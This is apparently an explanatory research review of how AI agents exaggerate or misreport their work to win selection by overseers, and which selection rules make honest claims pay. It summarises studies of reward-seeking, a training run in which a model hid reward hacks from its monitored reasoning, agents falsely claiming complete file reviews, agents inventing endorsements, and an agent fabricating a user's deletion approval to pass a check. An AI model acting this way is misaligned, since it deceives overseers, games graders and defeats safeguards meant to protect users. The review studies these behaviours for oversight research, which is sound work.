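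Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intended behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

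In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

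The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader valued task completion didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader valued honesty made it keep its promises, even though its developer supposedly wanted the task finished. This is somewhat encouraging, but it also means that good behavior in a test may depend on what the model thinks the test rewards.

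The late version also followed the grader more than the early one on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. But the pattern may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

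These graders scored one output at a time, so the models weren't competing for slots. But a tournament judge is also a kind of grader, and a model trained on its choices might learn to reason about the judge in the same way. If so, it would probably exaggerate less for a judge it expected to check its claims and more for one it thought was easily impressed.

The variety of training tasks may affect which of the two a model learns. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads 100 training updates evenly over 20 kinds of task, only 5 can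 reinforce a trick that works just in sales pitches, while all 100 could reinforce working out what the grader wants. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

### Penalties for admitting a problem

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists "downplaying issues" among the ways current AI systems try to score well on tasks. Training on adopted proposals could make this much more common, because an overseer who subtracts stated risks from stated benefits penalizes proposers for admitting risks.

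Suppose every proposal has an average benefit of 115 and carries the accident risk from the first section, with an expected harm of 15. Half of the drafts mention the risk and half leave it out. The overseer adopts the top fifth of a large pool, and the stated values vary as much as in the running example. About 17% of the adopted drafts mention the risk. If the next version of the model mentions it at that rate and the overseer chooses again, the share falls to about 3%, although the proposals are just as dangerous as before. This is an original calculation, and real training would probably move the model only part of the way in each round.

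Google came across a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run that penalized the model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not writing about a hack that it still used.

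Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common during training. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The share of hacks that it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

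If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty did little to reduce open hacking and roughly quadrupled hidden hacking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the most likely reason the model mentioned a smaller share of its hacks.

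The run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and concerned private reasoning rather than a proposal written for an overseer. But the same pressure exists if a proposal loses points for each risk it admits and none for those it omits. Google could find the unmentioned hacks because it could examine the model's solutions. An overseer with only a written summary would see fewer admitted problems and could easily take that as progress.

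## How accurately AI agents report their own work when they have no rival

To tell whether competition makes agents exaggerate, researchers need to know how often agents misreport their work when they have no rival. Experiments in which every agent has a rival, such as Ying and colleagues' bidding contest, don't measure this baseline. If the baseline is high, removing the competition won't make the reports reliable.

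The best baseline data come from reports on finished work, because researchers can compare what an agent claims to have done with a log of what it did.

### Reports checked against the agent's log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test with five tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure (100 files), a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks based on 519 documents. Each set of files fits within the context window of all eight proprietary models tested. The prompts don't encourage cheating, and they include a request that the agent explain how it scoped its review.

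An agent overclaims if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, such as saying it read a file it never opened. This can be checked by comparing the report with the log, without judging whether the agent meant to deceive or just lost track of its progress. The quality of the work doesn't matter either, so an agent that finds every defect after reading half the files still overclaims if it says it read them all. Inflation is a similar concept because it also compares a claim with the proposer's own evidence.

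Software searched each log for lines of text that appear in only one file, and counted a file as opened if the agent or any of its subagents saw at least one of that file's unique lines. For each review that missed a file, an LLM judge decided whether the report falsely claimed to be complete, admitted the gap, or didn't mention it. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it made the false claim or didn't mention the gap.

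Each of twelve models attempted every task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Agents missed at least one file in 774 of these runs (67.9%). When they missed files, they claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed complete | Gap unmentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading |
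|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
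| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

For every model, most incomplete reviews were misleading, but in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 hadn't read everything, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed that it had. Grok-4.6 rarely made that false claim, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. An overseer who checked only for false statements would have ranked Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest model.

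In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files, then reported reading all of them in full. It missed all three faulty proofs. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the text. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and the test counted this as a complete review. The overclaiming rate would therefore be higher under a stricter standard.

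The judge labeled each incomplete review eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report said the review was complete or just didn't mention the gap, and both count as misleading. This consistency doesn't prove that the labels were accurate.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. Even so, the results show that overclaiming can be very common without a rival, a threat or an instruction to persuade.

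### Missed defects

Each set of files contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claims hid the worse reviews but didn't cause them. Most of the difference came from how much the agents had read. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

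Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%). One reason is that admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. But across all the tasks, an overseer who preferred reports that claimed completeness would have received reviews that found more defects. An overseer can learn from an honest admission that more checking is needed, but one who only counts defects would miss that benefit.

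Agents can also misreport work on files they did open. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. When it approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step in corrected form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory, in which case the claim could have been an honest mistake. Counting opened files wouldn't catch this kind of error.

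### Choosing among reports like these

Agents in OverclaimBench weren't competing to have their work adopted, but its results can show how selection alone would affect the share of misleading reports. Of the 1,140 reports, 54.6% were misleading. Suppose an overseer draws two at random and adopts one. If only one admits a gap, the overseer adopts the other; otherwise, the choice is random. About 62% of the adopted reports would be misleading, even though no agent had changed what it wrote. (This original calculation ignores differences between tasks and models.) In a real contest, only a rate above that would be evidence that agents were responding to the competition.

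These tasks may be too hard for testing the effect of competition. If 96% of a model's incomplete reviews are already misleading without a rival, adding one can hardly raise the rate. Researchers would need easier tasks or a measure of how large each exaggeration is.

A proposal also differs from a report on finished work because its main claims are usually forecasts. A log can't disprove a predicted saving the way it can disprove a claim to have opened a file. An agent may also sincerely believe an optimistic forecast, whereas it has clear evidence in its context of which files it skipped. The 80% rate therefore can't be applied to forecasts of benefits. It applies more directly to supporting claims about past work, such as a claim that the agent tested its change on every module.

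### Requiring or forbidding subagents

In the main test, agents could choose whether to use subagents. Smyth and colleagues also ran a controlled test with three Claude and three GPT models. They told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work in half of the 1,200 runs and to do everything itself in the other half. The tasks and prompts were otherwise identical.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
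|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, and misleading reports became less common overall because fewer reviews had a gap to hide. If a gap remained, however, agents that had delegated were less likely to admit it. Claude Sonnet 5 produced slightly more misleading reports with subagents than without, 48 instead of 45 out of 100, although more of its reviews were complete. (The counts of admissions and the shares of all reviews follow from the paper's percentages.)

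A coordinating agent that receives only summaries from its subagents may not know which files they skipped, so it could unknowingly repeat a subagent's false claim to have read everything. The coverage measure combines everything the coordinator and its subagents read, so it doesn't show which of them introduced the error. The coordinator's overseer gets a misleading report whichever agent was the source of the error.

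### Complaints from developers

Evidence suggests that agents misreport their work in ordinary use as well as in difficult tests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 publicly logged sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer visibly corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In a typical case, the agent said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed.

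That comes to about 3,640 episodes, or about one for every six sessions, though some sessions may contain several. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or quietly worked around, so the true number is probably higher. The cause was unclear from the log in almost half of the self-reporting episodes.

Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't mean that agents became less honest. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent per developer message. Misreporting also made up more of the complaints in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. Within command-line sessions and code-editor sessions separately, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

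Agents rarely fixed these problems unprompted. Among episodes of every kind that ended in a visible resolution, 91.49% required the developer to object first, while agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. A developer who works with one agent for an hour has many chances to object, but an overseer comparing ten finished summaries may have none.

### Developers' own system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, includes a measure of "false completion claims", or claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. In about 3,200 simulated investigations, one model tried to draw out bad behavior and another scored the results. Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier Claude models or less, and it was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. Anthropic cautions that these scores are mainly useful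 for comparing models. A model that compares well can still mislead users often. Opus 5 also had the lowest misleading rate on OverclaimBench, but it misled users in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained of unfinished work and unsupported claims, some based on invented data. Anthropic's review of about 1.5 million training episodes found cases, mostly in mathematics, where the model described reasoning or checks that it had not carried out. In one, a puzzle about folding a cube, the model chose option B in its private reasoning because that was the "typical answer", but told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. The model had no rival, but its answers were graded during training, so working alone doesn't remove every incentive to look good.

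Anthropic also asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. The review noted preliminary evidence that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which the draft had not discussed. Anthropic gave no rate for this behavior. It called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study settings with several agents.

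Newer models may report more accurately whether they have finished a task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. The card acknowledges that its coverage of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks is relatively thin, so the improvement may not extend to a coordinator that summarizes other agents' work.

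In one incident in that card, an approval check required the user's explicit permission for a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation granting it that the user had never written. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs it monitored. They are far rarer than ordinary overclaiming but more serious, because they defeat a safeguard instead of just making the work look better.

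According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding use.

### Emails that grew more exaggerated

Agents' pitches to outsiders resemble proposals more than their work reports do. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a shared chat. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting things the agents had made. Most contained factual errors. The agents also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

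In one campaign, the agents promoted an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, the only charity to reply, turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that a senior director had tested it, and then that the charity had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", although its memory file still recorded the rejection.

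The exaggeration seems to have built up as agents reused one another's claims and their own earlier ones. In a second campaign, for a puzzle game, most of the Claude agents started out fairly accurate but strayed from the facts after about five to ten emails, and went on to invent users, testimonials and engagement figures. A coordinator that summarizes subagents' summaries could compound errors in a similar way, especially if nobody checks the original evidence.

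Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning. Before inventing user numbers, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven emails that were all truthful, while GPT-5 sent the same number and invented endorsements.

These are selected examples from older models, with no systematic count of each kind of falsehood. The agents weren't competing for a fixed number of slots, but charities and journalists have limited attention, and the agents were plainly trying to win some of it. There was no comparison in which the agents described the same tool to someone they didn't need to persuade, so it is unclear how much of the falsehood came from pitching and how much from a general tendency to make things up.

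## Whether overseers can tell inflated proposals from sound ones

Exaggeration pays only if the overseer rewards it. In the running example, adding 10 to a claim raises a proposer's chance of a slot from 20% to about 42% because the overseer believes what it reads. An overseer who subtracts the extra 10 whenever it notices the exaggeration puts the proposer back at 20%, so the proposer loses nothing by trying. An overseer who rejects the proposal outright still has to catch more than about half of all exaggerations before honesty becomes the better choice. (This original calculation assumes honest rivals and no false accusations.)

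Most evidence on how often people and language models catch inflated claims comes from settings where nobody was competing to have a proposal adopted, but it still shows what overseers tend to notice.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of research ideas with their ratings of the finished work. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas and human researchers wrote 19, all on new ways of prompting language models. They assigned each idea at random to a researcher interested in its topic, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the ideas and later the papers on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which ideas came from AI.

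| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure in the first stage, but lower on every measure in the second. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. The reviewers and some of the questions changed between the two stages, which could have lowered scores in general, but that wouldn't explain why the human ideas' scores held steady on three of the four measures.

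Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished papers found missing comparisons, heavy computing needs and methods that didn't generalize. The earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked these problems.

Some of the AI proposals also promised more than a three-month project could deliver. Six of them planned to have people, such as native speakers of several languages, evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, the promised human study was a major reason for the high excitement scores. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions, so this kind of overpromising explains only a small part of the fall in scores.

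The AI agent had no instructions to outdo a rival, and its proposals didn't quantify their benefits. The study therefore measures how much experts overrated AI proposals but can't show how much the agent inflated them.

### How much of the fall was chance

Chance could have entered in two places, one of which is the choice of ideas to carry out. The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Reviewers in that study gave the two sets of AI ideas average scores of 5.48 and 5.57 for expected effectiveness, but the AI ideas that researchers went on to complete had averaged 6.00. The completed human ideas had averaged 4.83, below the average of 5.10 for all the human ideas.

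If those differences came entirely from reviewers' errors, the fair starting points would be about 5.5 and 5.1. The AI ideas would then have fallen by about 1.4 points instead of 1.9, and the human ideas by 0.3 instead of almost nothing. The gap between the two falls would shrink from 1.8 points to about 1.1. (This is an original calculation.) Such errors could therefore explain up to about two-fifths of the reported gap in effectiveness.

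Chance could also have played a part when the agent chose which of its own ideas to submit. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a language model ranked these through pairwise comparisons. Picking the top few from 200 can inflate their ranking scores (the optimizer's curse), but it would inflate the experts' scores only if the experts and the ranking model made the same mistakes. The two seem to have agreed on very little. When Si and colleagues tested whether the model could tell the experts' top-rated ideas from their lowest-rated ones, it was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the remaining fall therefore probably reflects a real tendency to overrate these AI ideas as a group.

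An overseer who used the experts' scores to fill a slot would add a new selection effect on top of that tendency. Among AI ideas, the correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the work was only 0.17, though 24 ideas are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Suppose it is really zero. The best-looking of ten AI ideas would then have an expected score of about 7.4 on paper and 4.1 once carried out. About 1.9 points of that shortfall would come from picking the top score, and the other 1.4 from overrating all ten. (This original calculation uses the spread of scores in the 2024 study.)

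The experts also paid little attention to whether an idea was practical. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility. A proposer would therefore have gained little by hiding a practical obstacle from these reviewers. If an overseer told reviewers to give feasibility more weight, they would choose better among honest proposals, but dishonest proposers would have more reason to hide obstacles.

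### Promotional language in grant applications

Grant applications are closer to the case of competing AI agents, because scientists compete for limited funding. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unparalleled", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The foundation, a large private funder, accepted 16.8% of them. The median application used about one promotional word in every hundred.

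Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for factors such as the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and age. For a median application, this would raise the chance of funding from about 15% to 20%. From the lowest to the highest rate of promotional words in the data, the estimated chance rose from 11% to 21%. A smaller sample of applications to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation showed a similar pattern.

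These figures don't show that the words persuaded anyone, because applicants with better projects may write about them more enthusiastically. Applications with more promotional words also cited unusual combinations of earlier research more often and, when funded, led to papers in more prominent journals. Unusual citations had no significant link to funding, so they can't explain the result, but other aspects of quality might. The word list is also broad enough to include "reproducible", "interdisciplinary" and "experienced", which can be accurate descriptions of a project or its team.

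In an experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in grant applications with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". A language model then rated most of the applications as less positive, which is unsurprising because the replaced words were positive. No grant reviewer read the altered versions. A convincing test would send the original and altered versions of the same application to different reviewers.

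In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health and found that 130 promotional adjectives became more frequent between 1985 and 2020. This would make sense if applicants believed that such words helped, but the data contain no rejected applications, so they can't show whether the words did help. Any advantage would also disappear if everyone used the same language.

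### Language models and overstated benefits

Medical research provides a cleaner test, because researchers can rewrite a report while keeping the trial the same. Reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits is called "spin", which is very close to inflation. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts that made a cancer treatment sound promising even though the trial had found no significant benefit on its main measure. Each abstract had a matching version without spin, of nearly the same length. The researchers asked 22 language models to rate how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

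Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 points for medical experts in an earlier study of the same abstracts. All 22 models were more susceptible than the experts, but they all date from 2024 or earlier.

When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, and the average model was right 67% of the time. Even the models that were best at spotting spin rated the treatments too favorably when not asked to look for it. Asking a model in a single prompt to check for spin and then rate the treatment cut spin's average effect on the ratings to 1.14 points. Giving the model its own earlier answer about whether the abstract contained spin helped less, leaving an effect of 2.59 points, and didn't help at all in a broader set of 150 abstracts.

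The exaggeration also carried over into summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language. Three of the same models then rated the treatments from these summaries, and gave ratings 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. A coordinating agent's summaries could similarly pass on its subagents' exaggerations.

An overseer's judgment can also depend on information unrelated to the proposal's quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) matched texts for quality and varied the source shown to the judge. The displayed source affected the scores, while the real source had no significant effect. Hiding the proposers' names would remove this particular bias.

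A judge that inspects the evidence itself can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judging agents that checked whether another agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, and it judged the run a failure. Here the false assessment counted against good work, but a proposer could also try to win approval for its plan by claiming that an expert had already approved it.

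LLM judges also seem to share at least one bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match how that model described itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not. Neither length nor enthusiastic wording explained the match. An overseer could therefore mistake agreement between an agent's self-description and several LLM judges for confirmation that the description is accurate.

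### Fatal flaws in the text

A judge swayed by attractive wording might still reject a proposal with an obvious defect. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with short business proposals. Some were sound, and others were persuasive but contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text. A flawed proposal might promise savings larger than the department's whole budget, or let an AI agent spend money without limit.

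Five copies of GPT-4o, acting as a company's board, voted on each proposal after reading an AI adviser's analysis. The researchers compared four of these boards, giving all five members of each board the same attitude toward AI.

| Board's attitude | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral, uses AI | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
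| Skeptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

If half of submissions were flawed, about 44% of the proposals approved by the neutral board would be flawed, compared with 13% for the skeptical board (an original calculation). The skeptical board rejected no more of the sound proposals than the board that trusted AI did. Its instructions emphasized manual verification and strict oversight, so the model could evidently find many of the flaws when instructed to check carefully.

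Part of the difference came from proposals to hand decisions over to AI agents, where a board's attitude toward AI would matter most. The neutral board approved 95% of the flawed proposals of this kind, but also 58% of those about ordinary operations, such as finance and supply chains.

GPT-4o, an old model, wrote the proposals, checked the flaws, advised the boards and cast the votes. It may have had the same blind spots as a judge that it had as an author. A newer model, or one from a different company, might do much better. The boards also judged each proposal separately and could approve as many as they liked, so the experiment doesn't show whether a flawed proposal would beat a sound one if the boards could approve only a limited number.

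### When a reviewer objects

An overseer could ask a separate reviewer to look for problems, but must then decide whether to believe the reviewer. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. An agent proposed one of seven policies. The chosen policy had to protect one party from too large a loss and then do as well as possible for everyone. A reviewer saw the same information and could recommend a different policy.

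When the reviewer's recommendation was always final, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then tried an "evidence gate", which let the reviewer overrule the agent only by correctly showing that the proposal broke the protection rule and that the replacement did not. The gate preserved all 96 correct proposals and fixed as many of the rule-breaking ones as before.

The gate also blocked useful changes to proposals that obeyed the rule but weren't the best available. That loss was small in the policy task. In a second task, choosing public projects within a budget, the gate reduced the share of such proposals that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral. Whether the gate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the original proposals are already right.

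Letting the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else had opposite effects on the two models. Given this choice, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model referred any case to someone else.

These tasks have exact answers, and the agents made no exaggerated claims, but the results show that a reviewer's objections need checking as much as a proposer's promises. An evidence gate suits objections such as "this plan exceeds the budget", which the overseer can confirm from the figures. An objection that the proposer has probably left out a risk would be much harder to get through the gate.

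### Unreliable informants and missing facts

Overseers can catch a lie more easily when several agents know the same facts. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing contradictions between the reports.

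As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, which suggests that some of the older judges' weaknesses will fade. But the model could learn whom to trust over many decisions, and the scouts described the same world. Competing proposers usually describe different plans, and an overseer in a one-round tournament sees each proposer only once.

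A second experiment by Anthropic is the closest evidence on omitted risks. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent that knew all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or the others gave it too little weight, even though no agent had a reason to hide anything. Proposers competing for a slot would also have a motive to omit risks.

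One abstract in the spin study, for example, called a breast cancer treatment "well tolerated" and gave no death rates. The version without spin added that 35.4% of patients on the treatment had died, compared with 33.5% on the alternative. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but somebody who read only the original abstract couldn't have considered it.

Overseers therefore have a reasonable chance of catching inflation that conflicts with evidence they have, such as a budget, a trial result or another agent's report, especially if they are told to look for it. They are much worse at discounting enthusiasm about work that nobody has done yet. Omitted risks are the hardest to catch, because the proposal makes no claim about them that could be checked. If the proposer in the earlier example left out the 5% chance of an accident, even a skeptical overseer would probably miss it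 unless another agent knew about the danger and mentioned it.

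## Selection rules that make honest claims pay

An overseer who can't reliably spot inflated claims can instead change what a proposer gains by making them. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules that make honesty each participant's best choice. Most of their rules for choosing among competing proposals require some verification, meaning a check of a claim against evidence, and are designed to get honest claims with as few checks as possible. These rules also depend on the overseer announcing the rule beforehand and sticking to it, even if that later means adopting a proposal that looks weak.

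### Checking before adoption

Suppose two proposers compete for one slot. Each knows what its proposal is worth, which is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 110. The overseer can check a proposal's true value, but loses 2.5 points each time it does. If it always checks the higher claim and adopts that proposal only if the claim is true, neither proposer can win by lying. The adopted proposal is worth 103.3 on average, or 100.8 after subtracting the 2.5 points for the check. Adopting one at random without checking would bring 100 on average.

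*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows that the best rule for this kind of problem is a "favored-agent mechanism", in which the overseer names one proposer as the favorite in advance and sets a threshold for the others.

1. If no other proposer claims more than the threshold, the overseer adopts the favorite's proposal without checking anything.
2. If another proposer does claim more, the overseer checks the highest claim, even if the favorite made it.
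3. If the claim is true, the overseer adopts that proposal. If it is false, the slot goes to someone else.

In the example, the best threshold is 100. Half the time the rival claims less than that, and the favorite wins unchecked. The overseer pays for half as many checks, and its average after costs rises to 101.7. (The figures in this example are original calculations.)

Lying doesn't help the favorite. If every rival's claim is below the threshold, the favorite wins whatever it claims. Otherwise it can win only with the highest claim, which the overseer checks. A rival whose honest claim would be below the threshold could win only by inflating it, and the check would expose that. The rule saves checks because the overseer doesn't need to check anyone when all the rivals' claims are below the threshold. The rivals have no reason to fake claims that make them lose, and the favorite's claim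 doesn't affect the outcome.

The threshold is the point where being able to choose gains the overseer as many points as a check uses up. The favorite's proposal falls below a threshold of 100 half the time, by 5 points on average. Having an alternative worth 100 would therefore gain the overseer 2.5 points, the same number that the check uses up.

Having a favorite saves the overseer very little when there are many rivals and each check uses few points. With ten proposers and the same threshold, the overseer can skip the check only when all nine rivals fall below 100, which happens once in 512 contests. If a check used 8.1 points, the threshold would rise to 108, and the overseer could skip the check 39% of the time.

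Other things being equal, the best favorite is a proposer whose claims are hard to check, or whose proposals are better on average or less variable. The favorite may rarely win. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival nearly always clears the threshold. But the model treats how hard claims are to check as fixed. If agents learned over many contests that being hard to check made them the favorite, they would have a reason to submit plans nobody could check.

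The model also assumes that a check reveals the proposal's true value, but when that value depends on future results, such as next year's savings, no check can reveal it before adoption.

### Fewer checks than slots

*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an overseer that adopts several proposals but can check only a smaller number. Checks within that limit are free and, again, perfectly accurate.

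Suppose ten proposers compete for two slots, with values between 90 and 110 as before, and the overseer can check one claim. Adopting the two highest claims and checking one of them at random wouldn't keep proposers honest. A proposer whose project is worth 90 would never win by admitting it, but would win half the time by claiming 110.

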